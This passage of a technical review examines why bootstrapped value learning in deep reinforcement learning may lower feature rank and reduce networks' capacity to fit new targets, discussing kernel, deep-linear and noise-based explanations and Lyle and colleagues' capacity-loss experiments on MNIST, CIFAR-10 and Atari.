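The paper's abstract reports the phenomenon on both Atari and Gym, offline and online, but the online Gym results were mixed. When Kumar and colleagues raised SAC's update-to-data ratio on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, srank increased and the agents performed well. On Ant, a four-legged body and the most complex of the four, srank fell with more updates and returns got worse.

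In all four tasks, srank and performance moved in the same direction, which fits the association Kumar and colleagues proposed. But the results in three of the four contradict the idea that more bootstrapped updates generally lower rank. The same algorithm had lost rank on three Gym tasks when it trained on fixed data, so fresh data may be enough to prevent the fall on easier tasks.

In 2026, Bu and colleagues provided a partial comparison by running SAC at four update-to-data ratios. The table shows their results beside the earlier ones. The percentages are median falls in entropy rank over 30,000 environment steps, measured from its peak after learning began.

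| Task | srank with more updates (Kumar and colleagues) | Fall at ratio 2 (Bu and colleagues) | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Rises | 6% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Hopper | Rises | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Walker2d | Rises | 14% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Ant | Falls | 61% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Humanoid | Not reported | 1% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

The two studies agree about Ant, and neither found that extra updates substantially reduce rank on HalfCheetah or Hopper. They disagree about Walker2d, where Bu and colleagues found that rank fell further with each increase in the ratio.

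Several differences could explain this. The studies used different rank measures, and Bu and colleagues deliberately trained very large value networks, with 2,048 units per layer and batches of 2,048. On Walker2d these networks tended to diverge. At ratios of 8 and 16, they had to stop all 18 runs because the loss had exploded, so the falls in rank at those ratios come from networks whose values were growing out of control. When they trained standard 256-unit networks with smaller batches at a ratio of 16, none of the 24 runs diverged in 40,000 steps. They did not report the rank of these smaller networks, so network size remains only a possible explanation.

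The 90% fall in Ant at a ratio of 4 comes from agents that failed to learn the task. Bu and colleagues never saw a positive return from an Ant agent at that ratio, even in runs of 80,000 steps. The fall is therefore weak evidence of what happens to the features of an agent that is succeeding.

### Later tests on Atari and in supervised learning

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) ran the largest follow-up to the offline experiments, reported in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. They too found that DQN's srank collapsed at default settings. Srank did not collapse at default settings under behaviour cloning, which trains a network by supervised learning to predict the dataset's action for each state. Like Kumar and colleagues, they found that Monte Carlo targets led to higher rank.

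Other results from Gulcehre and colleagues narrow the original claims. Collapse was milder with larger datasets, although four times as much data had not prevented it. Behaviour cloning, which does not bootstrap, also collapsed when they raised the learning rate, so bootstrapping cannot be necessary for srank to collapse. They concluded that bootstrapping alone does not fully explain the collapse. In their larger hyperparameter sweeps, the link between srank and performance largely disappeared.

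Learning rate may reconcile the two studies. Kumar and colleagues compared different targets under the same settings, so their controls show that bootstrapping can determine whether the rank collapses at those settings, but not what would happen at other learning rates. A large enough learning rate can apparently cause a collapse even when the labels are fixed and correct.

Rank does not fall in every online agent. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked srank in an ordinary DQN, used as a baseline for a new method, on Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. srank started at about 107 out of a possible 128 and rose to about 119 over roughly 40 million steps. A slow decline should have been visible in a run this long. The result fits Kumar and colleagues' observation that srank can rise in online agents that reuse their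 data less, but the simpler game may also have contributed.

Researchers still use srank as a diagnostic. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) tracks it in the value and policy networks of agents that train offline and then continue learning online. The paper computes srank from 1,024 offline samples after centring the features. Kumar and colleagues did not centre theirs, so the two papers' values are not directly comparable.

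Supervised networks give further reason not to treat a fall in rank as a sign of bootstrapping. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracked a different version of effective rank in networks learning to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. After a short initial phase, this rank fell sharply, and it fell faster and further in larger networks. In the largest fully connected network, it dropped to as little as 1/300 of its earlier value. These numbers are not comparable with srank because the measure rescales the features by the size of the network's weights.

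Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that rank also declines in supervised learning and that this usually helps a network generalise. They argued that bootstrapping makes the decline steeper, and that this steeper decline can remove distinctions the value network still needs.

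## Why bootstrapping might lower rank

The gridworld and Atari controls suggest that bootstrapping contributes to rank loss, but they do not show how it would remove feature directions. Kumar and colleagues proposed two mathematical explanations alongside those experiments, and a year later several of them published a third, which narrowed the original claim. Each explanation replaces the network or its training with something simple enough to analyse. All three assume a fixed policy, so the target for a state-action pair is its reward plus the discounted value of the pairs that follow it.

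### Repeated smoothing in kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the value of an input from the training targets of similar inputs, and a fixed function, the kernel, measures the similarity. Very wide neural networks behave roughly like this when they train. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty of strength c that favours smooth value functions, to imitate a network that takes only a limited number of gradient steps on each set of targets. Fitting a list of targets y then gives the predictions

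Q = A y, where A = G(cI + G)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and G is a table of similarities between the training pairs. The matrix A smooths the targets. If G multiplies a pattern of values by a factor g (an eigenvalue of G), A multiplies that pattern by g/(c + g). With c = 1, a pattern with g = 10 keeps 91% of its size, and one with g = 1.02 keeps about half.

Now let the model bootstrap. It starts with all values at zero, so the first targets are just the rewards R, and Q₁ = AR. The second targets are R + γPQ₁, where P holds the probabilities of moving from each pair to each other pair. Fitting them gives Q₂ = A(R + γPAR) = A(I + S)R, where S = γPA. Each further round adds another power of S:

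Q_k = A M_k R, where M_k = I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1)

Suppose S is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 0.9 and 0.5. Then M_k is also diagonal, and each diagonal entry s of S becomes 1 + s + s² + … + s^(k−1) in M_k.

| Rounds (k) | Larger value of M_k | Smaller value of M_k | Smaller ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 2.00 | 0.31 |
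| Limit | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

The two values start equal and move apart because powers of the larger entry of S keep contributing long after powers of the smaller one are close to zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for any S that is normal, meaning that its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. They show that every smaller singular value of M_k falls relative to every larger one along an infinite sequence of rounds. The srank of M_k therefore never rises from one round in that sequence to the next, though it can rise temporarily in between. If S is also positive semi-definite (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues), the smaller singular values fall relative to the larger ones in every round.

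The theorem as printed also includes a false claim, that the ratio for M_k never exceeds the corresponding ratio for S. In the example, the ratio for S is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the ratio for M_k exceeds this in the first three rounds. If the entries of S are instead 0.5 and 0.1, their ratio is 0.2, but the ratio for M_k only falls from 1 towards 0.56, so the bound fails in every round. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that the ratios fall but does not establish this bound, so the conclusion about srank does not depend on it.

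Normality is a strong assumption. With no smoothing, A is the identity and S is normal only if P is. P is normal only if the probabilities of entering each pair, summed over all the pairs that lead to it, equal 1. A maze in which many paths lead to one goal violates this condition. Kumar and colleagues state an analogous result for nearly all matrices, using a version of srank based on eigenvalues. They measured both versions of srank on the features in offline DQN runs and in the gridworld, and the two followed almost the same course.

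### How much collapse the kernel model explains

In the two-value example, srank always stays at 2 because the larger value ends up with only 83% of the total, well below the 99% needed for srank to fall to 1.

With more directions, the srank of M_k can fall, but only to about half the size of the matrix if S is positive semi-definite and none of its eigenvalues exceeds γ = 0.99. Every singular value of M_k then lies between 1 and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The values that srank leaves out can make up at most 1% of the total, and each is at least 1, so there must be roughly one value near 100 for every value left out. On Atari, the srank of the features often fell to between 4% and 20% of the maximum. The comparison is loose because the features form a different matrix, but under these assumptions the srank of M_k cannot fall nearly that far.

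The full map from rewards to values, A M_k, can be more uneven, because A may almost erase some patterns. But a single supervised fit also applies A, so the question is how much unevenness bootstrapping adds. In the simplest case, every state leads back to itself, so with γ = 0.99 the correct value is 100 times the reward. We can use the two patterns above, with g = 10 and g = 1.02, which give the example's S to two decimal places.

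| Method | Pattern with g = 10 | Pattern with g = 1.02 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| One fit to the correct values | 90.9 | 50.5 | 0.56 |
| Endless bootstrapping | 9.1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

Endless bootstrapping multiplies the reward by g/(c + (1 − γ)g). A single fit to the correct values would give the same result with a smoothing penalty 1/(1 − γ) = 100 times stronger. A mild preference for smooth functions therefore acts like a much stronger one when it is applied at each round to targets it has already smoothed. The effect depends on the strength of the penalty. If c is 0.01 instead of 1, endless bootstrapping gives 90.9 and 50.5, the same values that the single fit gave with c = 1.

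But M_k can also grow more uneven, and its srank can fall, simply because the values are becoming correct, so unevenness is not always a sign of damage. When c is zero, the model fits every target exactly and M_k converges to (I − γP)⁻¹, the exact map from rewards to values. In many environments, M_k still grows more uneven as it converges. This matrix, (I − γP)⁻¹, is called the successor representation because its entries measure how often, with discounting, each state will follow each other state. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) links its effective rank to the spectrum of the transitions and proposes ways to lower that rank for an algorithm that needs low-rank targets.

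The model also has no learned features, because its kernel stays fixed. M_k describes how rewards turn into values, whereas the experiments measured the features in the last hidden layer. Kumar and colleagues treat the feature matrix as the practical counterpart of M_k but do not derive one from the other. The model does reproduce the gridworld result with fresh weights, because each of its rounds also starts from scratch and takes only its targets from the previous round.

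### Growth of singular values in a deep linear network

The second explanation does include learned features. It uses a deep linear network, which is a stack of N weight matrices with no rectifiers between them. The network can compute only linear functions of its input, but its learning dynamics are nonlinear because its output depends on the product of the matrices. Its features are W_φ x, where x is the input and W_φ is the product of all the weight matrices except the last.

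Kumar and colleagues assume infinitely small gradient steps and balanced layers, which means that neighbouring weight matrices before the last have the same singular values. A singular value σ of W_φ then changes at a rate proportional to

σ^(2 − 2/(N−1)) × push

where the push is the strength with which the gradient of the loss favours that direction.

For a four-layer network the exponent is 4/3. If two singular values start at 1 and 0.125 and receive the same push, the second has reached only 0.30 by the time the first reaches 8, so the ratio between them has risen from 8 to 27. With three layers the exponent is 1, so both values grow by the same factor under equal pushes, and the ratio rises only if the gradient favours the larger one. Under the same equation, a negative push makes large singular values shrink faster than small ones, which evens out the spectrum. By this argument, srank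 should fall only while the features are growing, as they were in the Atari runs where Kumar and colleagues plotted the singular values.

This step does not involve bootstrapping. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple linear models of training, explains that linear networks under ordinary supervision first learn the input directions that correlate best with the target, and train only as many directions as there are outputs. Gowda and Mittal cite work linking low rank to depth, in which deep networks without normalisation layers have a very low stable rank even before training. Earlier analyses assumed that the last layer was balanced too. Kumar and colleagues left that layer out of the assumption because their single-output network would otherwise have had features of rank one under any kind of training.

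### How the loss could compound

To connect rounds of training, Kumar and colleagues describe the outcome of round k as the solution to a different problem:

minimise: fitting error + λ_k × srank(W_φ)

The second term represents gradient descent's tendency toward low rank, and λ_k sets its strength. The paper does not derive this objective. It says that the true form of the tendency is unknown and that the srank penalty is a simplification, motivated by the uneven growth of the singular values. The rest of the argument therefore assumes that each round is biased toward a lower srank.

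Suppose every reward is zero, every state leads to itself, and there is no discounting. Each round's targets are then the network's own previous predictions, so keeping the old weights would give a fitting error of zero and leave srank unchanged. If λ is 0.1, and dropping one feature direction would reduce the rank penalty by 0.1 but raise the error by only 0.04, the total falls by 0.06 and the network drops the direction. The next round's targets come from the reduced network, so fitting them doesn't require the missing direction. In supervised learning, the labels would still contain that direction, so the error from dropping it would remain and training would keep pushing the network to restore it.

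However, srank does not fall if dropping any remaining direction would add more than 0.1 to the error, because keeping all of them is then the better solution.

Real targets also contain rewards and transitions, which can add directions. Let c_k be the largest increase in srank that they can cause in round k, and E_k the fitting error left at the end of it. The objective then gives

srank after round k ≤ srank after round k−1 + c_k − E_k/λ_k

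provided that the network could represent the new targets exactly if it had to. Adding up the rounds gives the compounding effect. Whether srank falls overall depends on c_k, and Kumar and colleagues say that their assumptions do not settle its sign in general. They estimated it on Seaquest, leaving out the rewards. In one pair of runs the transitions mostly lowered the srank of the targets' features, and in the other their effect was small or positive.

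Kumar and colleagues prove a stronger result for values that have almost converged. The targets then differ very little from the network's previous predictions, and c_k is zero if the difference is small enough. As when a network trains on its own predictions, srank then cannot rise, and it falls if any fitting error remains. This suggests that collapse should begin late, and on Atari srank fell only after an initial period of learning. But the result covers a single round, and the researchers note that the update might push the values away from the fixed point, where the theorem no longer applies. In an experiment with a deep linear network close to its fixed point, drops in srank coincided with growing distance from that point.

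A linear network with a single output needs only one feature direction to fit one set of targets, because it can make its first feature equal to the desired prediction and give the others zero weight. Without some other restriction, the best solution to the penalised objective would therefore have an srank of 1 and no error after the first round. Kumar and colleagues do restrict the solutions to last-layer weights that gradient descent can reach, but they don't specify which weights those are, so a gradual decline over many rounds depends on this unspecified restriction as well as on the assumed penalty.

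### A preference created by noise

The third explanation starts from the noise that random batches add to gradient descent. A network with far more weights than training examples can usually fit all its targets in many ways. The training error does not change along some directions in weight space, so training does not correct for noise that moves the weights in those directions. Small systematic effects of the noise can then accumulate and favour some solutions over others. Earlier theory had found that, in supervised learning with noisy labels, these effects favour solutions with small gradients, meaning that the predictions change little when the weights do.

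Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, carried this analysis over to temporal-difference learning. They asked which weights, among those that fit every bootstrapped target exactly, would stay put under noisy updates. In the simplest version of their result, such weights must be a stationary point of

Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ Σ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)

along the directions that leave the training error unchanged. ∇Q lists how much a prediction changes with each weight, and each sum runs over the transitions in the dataset. The first sum is the supervised preference for small gradients. The second appears only with bootstrapping. Because of its minus sign, it rewards a large dot product between the gradients on the two sides of an update.

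Since Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), the gradient of Q with respect to the final layer's weights is the feature vector φ(s, a). The final layer's part of the second sum is therefore the dot product φ(s, a) · φ(s′, a′). Feature co-adaptation is the growth of this dot product during training. It is a problem because an update that raises the value of (s, a) also raises the value of (s′, a′), which raises the target.

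A small example shows how this can lead to divergence. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for (s, a) and 2 for (s′, a′), and all rewards are zero. With weight w, the prediction is w and the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w is positive, each update raises w and widens the gap between prediction and target, so the values diverge. Kumar and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning with fixed features cannot converge if the dot products of current and next features, summed across updates, reach 1/γ times the sum of the current features' squared lengths. In the example the two sums are 2 and 1, so the condition holds. It can hold only if the features of next pairs are longer, on the whole, than those of current pairs.

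Unlike the other two explanations, this one requires a non-linear model. In a model that is linear in its weights, the gradients of its output do not depend on the weights, so the expression above is constant and the noise cannot favor some weights over others. The mechanism therefore cannot occur in the kernel model.

The analysis also relies on strong assumptions. It is local and starts from weights that already fit every bootstrapped target. It uses Gaussian noise with a convenient structure, while the real noise of gradient descent depends on the data and the network in ways that researchers cannot write down in advance. It also has no separate target network. In a gridworld, Kumar and colleagues found that updating the target network every 10 steps instead of every 5 lowered the dot products, but delays of 50 steps or more raised them sharply, a result they did not explain.

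The step from gradients to features is also incomplete for the standard DQN, which has a separate set of final-layer weights for each action and features that depend only on the state. If the actions on the two sides of an update differ, their final-layer gradients involve different weights, so the dot product of those gradients is zero however similar the features are. Any pressure towards alignment would then have to come from the earlier layers.

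### Seen and unseen actions

The theory's prediction depends on whether the pair (s′, a′), whose value is used in the target, is also in the dataset as a pair to be trained on. This separates bootstrapping from another property of most value-based training.

Suppose each pair's gradient is a single number, 1 for (s, a) and 10 for (s′, a′). If (s′, a′) only supplies targets, the expression is 1² − 0.99 × 1 × 10 = −8.9, and a larger second gradient would lower it further. If (s′, a′) is also in the dataset and leads back to (s, a), its squared gradient is added too, and the total is 1 + 100 − 0.99 × (10 + 10) = 81.2. A larger second gradient would now raise the total. In general, when the pairs supplying the targets are the same pairs the network trains on, the expression cannot fall below (1 − γ) times the sum of the squared gradients, so minimising it favours small features, as in supervised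 learning. This comparison lets both gradients change, whereas the formal result holds the next pair's gradient constant, so the comparison indicates the direction of the pressure more than its strength.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on two Atari games, using a random 1% of the DQN Replay data for each. They trained networks in four ways, three of them with bootstrapped targets. Offline SARSA bootstraps from the next action the data-gathering agent took. The method they call TD-learning evaluates the same agent but bootstraps from the expected value over the actions it might have taken, some of which the dataset does not contain at that state.

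| Method | Bootstrapped? | Next action in the target | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on Monte Carlo returns | No | None | Low and flat |
| Offline SARSA | Yes | The one recorded in the data | Low and flat |
| TD-learning | Yes | Drawn from the data-gathering policy | Keep rising |
| Q-learning | Yes | The one with the highest predicted value | Keep rising |

Offline SARSA behaved like supervised regression even though it bootstraps. TD-learning did not, although both methods estimate the value of the same policy and should agree on average. The actions that TD-learning adds are ones the data-gathering agent would plausibly take but happened not to take in the recorded sample, so the problem is separate from the overestimation of actions far outside the data. Average predictions under TD-learning and Q-learning levelled off while the dot products kept rising, so the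 growth in dot products was not just a by-product of diverging values, though TD-learning did eventually become unstable.

A gridworld experiment showed the same pattern. The dataset had only 256 transitions, from a policy that took the best action 70% of the time. On two mazes, the dot products for both methods rose together at first. They then became larger for TD-learning than for offline SARSA, where they levelled off or fell.

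The controls in the 2020 paper did not separate the effects of bootstrapping and unseen actions. The comparison with Monte Carlo returns removed both, and the test with a fixed policy kept both, since its targets averaged over the policy's possible next actions. Offline SARSA separates them by bootstrapping only from recorded actions, and it did not produce co-adaptation. The cause is therefore more accurately described as bootstrapping from state-action pairs whose own values the network never trains on. Most practical algorithms do this because they take the next action from the current policy rather than the data. In Atari, where an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, almost any change of action produces an unseen pair.

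The comparison tracked dot products, though, which do not measure rank. If every feature vector becomes 10 times longer, the dot products grow a hundredfold but srank does not change. On Atari, the cosine similarity between consecutive features, which ignores their length, was generally close to 1, and Kumar and colleagues found it uninformative about failing agents. On Hopper, cosine similarity fell while the dot products rose. Much of the co-adaptation they observed could therefore be growth in the length of the features.

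Dot products can also rise while srank stays high, as happened with REM, an offline method that trains many value predictions on shared features. In plain DQN and CQL, rising dot products and srank collapse tended to occur together, and a penalty on the dot products usually prevented the collapse, even though the penalty does not include rank. Co-adaptation and rank collapse are therefore probably related, but the SARSA result establishes the cause of co-adaptation only and is indirect evidence about the cause of rank collapse.

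To test whether good solutions are stable, Kumar and colleagues started DQN and CQL from a trained network that played well and had small dot products. If the theory is right, continued training should move the weights away from this solution. Scores dropped immediately and the dot products grew, while the training loss stayed small. On Asterix, CQL's score fell from about 5,000 to about 2,000 within 100 iterations. The small loss rules out a simple failure to fit the targets, but the experiment did not vary the noise, so it does not show that noise caused the decline.

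### Models in which bootstrapping keeps the rank

Other theoretical work asks which features bootstrapping favours, and some of it yields no loss of rank at all.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, start with values stored in a table, without a neural network. Under temporal-difference learning, error along an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue λ shrinks at a rate of 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.99, an error shared equally by all states (λ = 1) keeps 90% of its size after 10 units of time, while an error along a direction with λ = 0 keeps less than 0.01%. Learning from Monte Carlo returns shrinks both errors at the same rate. Bootstrapping therefore quickly removes the differences between states that the transitions average out and leaves the components that shrink slowly, even when no rewards distinguish the states.

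They then extend this analysis to features, with many predictions sharing one set of features and the final-layer weights fixed at random values. Without rewards, the features line up with the slowest-changing eigenvectors and fade at different speeds, so the spectrum grows steadily more uneven. The proof requires the final layer to be fixed. When Lyle and Rowland trained it too, the features did not evolve as predicted. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney later applied this kind of analysis to agents that rarely see a reward.

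Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, make the opposite assumption, that the final layer adapts so fast that it is always optimal for the current features. The remaining temporal-difference error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, is then orthogonal to every feature. Because the features change only in the direction of this weighted error, they rotate, and ΦᵀΦ and all the singular values of the feature matrix Φ stay exactly constant. Under this assumption, no amount of bootstrapped training changes any rank measure based on those singular values.

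This is a clear counterexample to the idea that bootstrapping must lower rank, but it only covers a model in which the policy is fixed, the training states come from that policy, and each state's features can change independently. Tang and Munos also prove that the features improve in environments where every transition happens equally often in both directions, in the sense that a weighted error in the values never rises. In simulations of 100 random environments that probably violated this condition, the error still tended to fall, though not at every step. Practical agents lie between the two extremes, since they usually train all layers at the same learning rate. When Tang and Munos sped up the final layer of a DQN on Atari, it usually played worse, perhaps because the earlier layers then had less error to learn from.

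Bootstrapping can also change which directions the features cover without reducing their number. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) analyses networks that predict the returns of many different reward signals from d features. Monte Carlo training leads the features to the d directions that explain the most variation in the true values. Bootstrapped training instead tends towards d directions whose span the transition matrix maps into itself. The two sets coincide when the transition matrix is symmetric and the reward signals are orthogonal to one another, but otherwise they usually differ. In some environments no suitable set exists for bootstrapped training. For example, when three states follow one another in a cycle, two bootstrapped features keep rotating instead of converging. The analysis does not imply fewer than d directions in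 any of these cases, so Monte Carlo and bootstrapped features can differ without differing in rank.

In the most recent analysis, *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a network with rectifiers. They constructed a family of environments in which the values depend on unknown quadratic combinations of the observations. They prove that a single bootstrapped update aligns the hidden layer with those combinations, and that updating all the layers reduces the prediction error more than updating the final layer alone. Even inaccurate value estimates for later stages of an episode can help the network learn features for earlier stages that offer no reward of their own.

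Li and colleagues bound the prediction error but do not analyse rank, and their setting lacks most of the conditions under which srank fell in experiments. Their agent collects fresh random play for each update and uses a separate network for each stage of the episode. The number of updates grows only with the length of the episode and the size of the observations. The offline Atari experiments updated one network millions of times on the same data.

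## How the ability to fit new targets is measured, and how it declines

Low-rank features limit what the final layer can express at a given moment, but further training also changes the earlier layers and may restore the missing directions. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney therefore tested directly whether trained networks could still fit new targets. They called this ability target-fitting capacity and called its decline capacity loss. Many later papers call the ability plasticity.

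### The procedure

Lyle and colleagues run the test on saved copies of an agent's network, so it does not affect the agent's own training. It has four steps:

1. Save the network's weights and the replay buffer at some point in training.
2. Create a second network with new random weights, whose outputs serve as the targets and never change.
3. Train the saved copy to reproduce those outputs on states from the replay buffer, for a fixed number of gradient steps.
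4. Record the mean squared error that remains, and average it over several random target networks.

In symbols, the result is

C = average over f and x of [ g(x; θ′) − f(x) ]²

Here f is a random target function, x is a state, g is the network under test, and θ′ are the weights the optimiser reaches from the saved weights within the budget. C is an error, so a higher value means less capacity, although the paper calls C itself the network's capacity.

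Lyle and colleagues test whether a network can fit targets from an unrelated random function. They avoid the agent's own bootstrapped targets, although fitting those is its real task, because a broken network could pass. If a network can output only zero and the agent has never found a reward, then with γ = 0.99 every target is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. The network fits these targets perfectly but cannot learn from the first reward the agent finds. The same network fails on the random function's targets. Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), also favours longer training budgets to avoid giving such networks good scores.

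Random targets measure a network's general ability to fit functions, which may not be the ability the agent needs. A network could become worse at fitting arbitrary functions and still fit the next set of values in its own game well. The definition does not specify the budget or the target functions, and different choices measure different abilities.

### Successive targets on MNIST

Lyle and colleagues first looked for capacity loss in supervised learning, where they could control how the targets changed. They took 1,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained fully connected networks of several widths and depths on up to 30 target functions in turn. Each network started on a new target function with its final weights from the previous one.

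They used three kinds of target. Two of them, smooth and hashed, come from a small random network with two hidden layers of 30 units. The table shows the targets of two images for which this network outputs 0.100 and 0.101.

| Kind | Target for an image | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Output × 10 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Hashed | Sine of (output × 1,000) | −0.51 | 0.45 |
| Threshold | 1 if the digit is below a threshold, otherwise 0 | Depends on the digit | Depends on the digit |

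Smooth targets suit a neural network, which tends to give similar outputs to similar images. Hashed targets remove nearly all of this structure, so the network has to memorise a separate value for each image. Threshold targets imitate sparse rewards. The threshold starts at 0, which makes every target zero, and rises by one with each task, so each change affects only the images of one digit.

With all three kinds, small networks ended later tasks with a higher error than earlier ones. Wider and deeper networks lost capacity more slowly, and the largest fitted later targets better than earlier ones. This improvement required roughly one million weights for the 1,000 images. Some of the larger networks kept their capacity on the easier targets but lost it on harder, less structured ones.

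The smooth and hashed results are better evidence of capacity loss than the threshold results. Within each of those two task types, all target functions come from the same distribution, so later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones. The first threshold task only requires an output of zero everywhere, whereas a threshold of 5 splits the digits in half, so some of the rise in error on the threshold tasks could come from increasing difficulty.

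These experiments show that capacity loss can happen, but not how common it is. Lyle and colleagues chose settings where they could observe it with the least time and computation. They describe a "sweet spot" where a new network can fit the targets well but not trivially. The test cannot detect a decline if the task is so easy that every network succeeds or so hard that even a new network fails. The paper's description lists 3,000 or 5,000 training steps per task, but the captions for the smooth and threshold results list 2,000.

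The MNIST tasks also differ from value learning in how the targets change. As Lyle's thesis notes, the networks trained on each task until the loss converged, whereas an agent's targets usually change before its network has fitted them. Each new smooth or hashed task replaces all the targets at once, while updating the target network usually changes most values only a little.

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, adjusting the number of changes to keep the total amount of relabelling the same. Replacing more labels at once did more damage to the networks' ability to fit new targets, and replacing 1% at a time did very little. The MNIST experiments may therefore overstate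 how much capacity a value network loses when its targets drift slowly.

### Saved Atari agents

Lyle and colleagues then applied the test to DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow on Amidar, Bowling, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They trained each agent for 50 million frames and saved its network and replay buffer every million frames. For each saved copy, they drew ten random target networks with the same architecture as the agent's. They repeated the experiment with five agents for each combination of game and algorithm.

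In most environments, later copies fitted the random targets "modestly worse" on average. The decline also appeared in games with frequent rewards, where feature rank did not consistently fall. The main text shows two games as examples, and the rest are in an appendix.

Each average covers 50 trials but only five independently trained agents, because each agent's weights are tested on ten targets. The experiment supports the claim that capacity loss occurs in ordinary value-based agents. But it covers only five games and the effect is modest, so it gives little basis for estimating how often capacity loss occurs across Atari or how much it harms play.

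The paper gives two different training lengths for this test. The main text gives 50,000 steps for each copy, and Lyle's thesis repeats that number. The appendix gives 10,000 steps with batches of 32. The caption to the full results also gives 10,000 steps, so the plotted errors probably come from the shorter runs.

The number of training steps affects what the test measures. The states came from the first 100,000 frames in each saved buffer. If each frame counts as one state, 10,000 steps use each state about three times on average, and 50,000 steps use it 16 times. The shorter test therefore depends more on how quickly a network learns, while the longer one comes closer to measuring what it can eventually fit.

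The test also requires a lot of computation. At 10,000 steps per target, testing one agent's 50 copies on ten targets each takes 5 million updates, while training the agent for 50 million frames takes only about 3.1 million at the usual settings. At 50,000 steps per target, the test would take 25 million. Lyle and colleagues introduced feature rank partly as an alternative that requires less computation.

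### Changes in the test states

Target-fitting error may rise because the training states change, not only because the network's weights do. Each saved copy of the network trained on states from its own replay buffer, so the states changed along with the agent, as they did in the rank measurements. Later buffers contain more varied states, and a random function may be harder for any network to fit on them. Training a new network on each saved buffer would show how much harder the task had become, but the published protocol does not describe this control.

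In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by turning image classification into a simple reinforcement learning task. The agent sees an image from one of ten classes, picks one of ten actions, and gets a reward of 1 if the action matches the class. In two of the task's three versions, the next image is random whatever the agent does. The agent's inputs therefore keep the same distribution throughout training, while its bootstrapped targets change.

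Researchers paused DQN agents every 5,000 steps and trained a copy of each network on ten random functions for 2,000 steps. The networks lost capacity even though the set of states was fixed, so changing states are not necessary for the decline. These tasks are much simpler than Atari games, so the result does not show how much of the capacity loss on Atari came from changing states.

### The size of the agent's predictions

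The original Atari test may also favour untrained networks. A new network's outputs are usually close to zero, and so are the targets if they come from another new network. A trained value network may predict values around 20, so its squared error starts near 400, and it has to remove this offset before it can fit the differences between states. A higher final error in the trained network could partly reflect this worse starting point.

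The 2023 version of the test corrects for the offset. Its targets are

a + sin(100,000 × f(x))

where f is a random network and a is the average prediction of the network under test. The sine makes the target for each state effectively random, much like the hashed MNIST targets. Lyle and colleagues also changed the score, subtracting the final error from the variance of the targets, so higher is better. The variance of these targets is about 0.5. A network that learns only the average scores 0, and one that fits every target exactly scores 0.5.

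Moving the targets to the network's average removes its initial disadvantage, but training on large values can also make the weights harder to train. Lyle and colleagues showed this in 2024. They first trained networks on fixed random targets for MNIST images, all shifted by the same constant, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, whether these had the same shift or were centred on zero.

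*Stop Regressing* (2024) describes a related experiment on CIFAR-10, in which networks learned five sets of sine targets in turn, with offsets of 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 and 5,000 steps for each set. Networks trained with squared error became worse at fitting the targets. Networks trained by classification, which predicted probabilities for ranges of values, reached about the same error at every offset. Because the offset rose with each new set, the experiment cannot separate the effect of larger targets from the effect of having learned earlier sets.

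These results matter for value networks because the values they predict often grow as the agent finds more reward. Some capacity loss may therefore come from the size of the values the network has learned rather than the number of different targets it has fitted.

### The training budget

A network that learns slowly can appear unable to fit a target if the test ends too early. In the 2023 experiments, Lyle and colleagues plotted the error over the course of the test for a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 task. Copies from early in training reached a low error quickly. Later copies were harder to train, and their error fell more slowly and less steadily. But it did not level off early at a high value, so they showed no sign of being stuck.

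Suppose an early copy and a later copy both start with an error of 1, which halves every 500 steps for the early copy and every 1,000 steps for the later one. After 2,000 steps the errors are 0.06 and 0.25, a clear difference. After 10,000 steps both are below 0.001, so the test would show almost no capacity loss.

The number of updates a test should allow depends on how long the agent has to adapt. In the offline Atari runs described earlier, the target network changed every 2,000 updates, so a network that needs 10,000 updates to fit new values would fall behind its targets. But if the targets change little each time, the network never has to learn a whole new function within one interval, so a short test on random targets is stricter than the agent's ordinary task.

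A high error also does not mean that the loss of capacity is permanent. Lyle and colleagues point out that a network can enter a region of weights where learning is slow and later leave it. Even a temporary decline can harm an agent, because the agent collects its next data with its current policy.

### The optimiser

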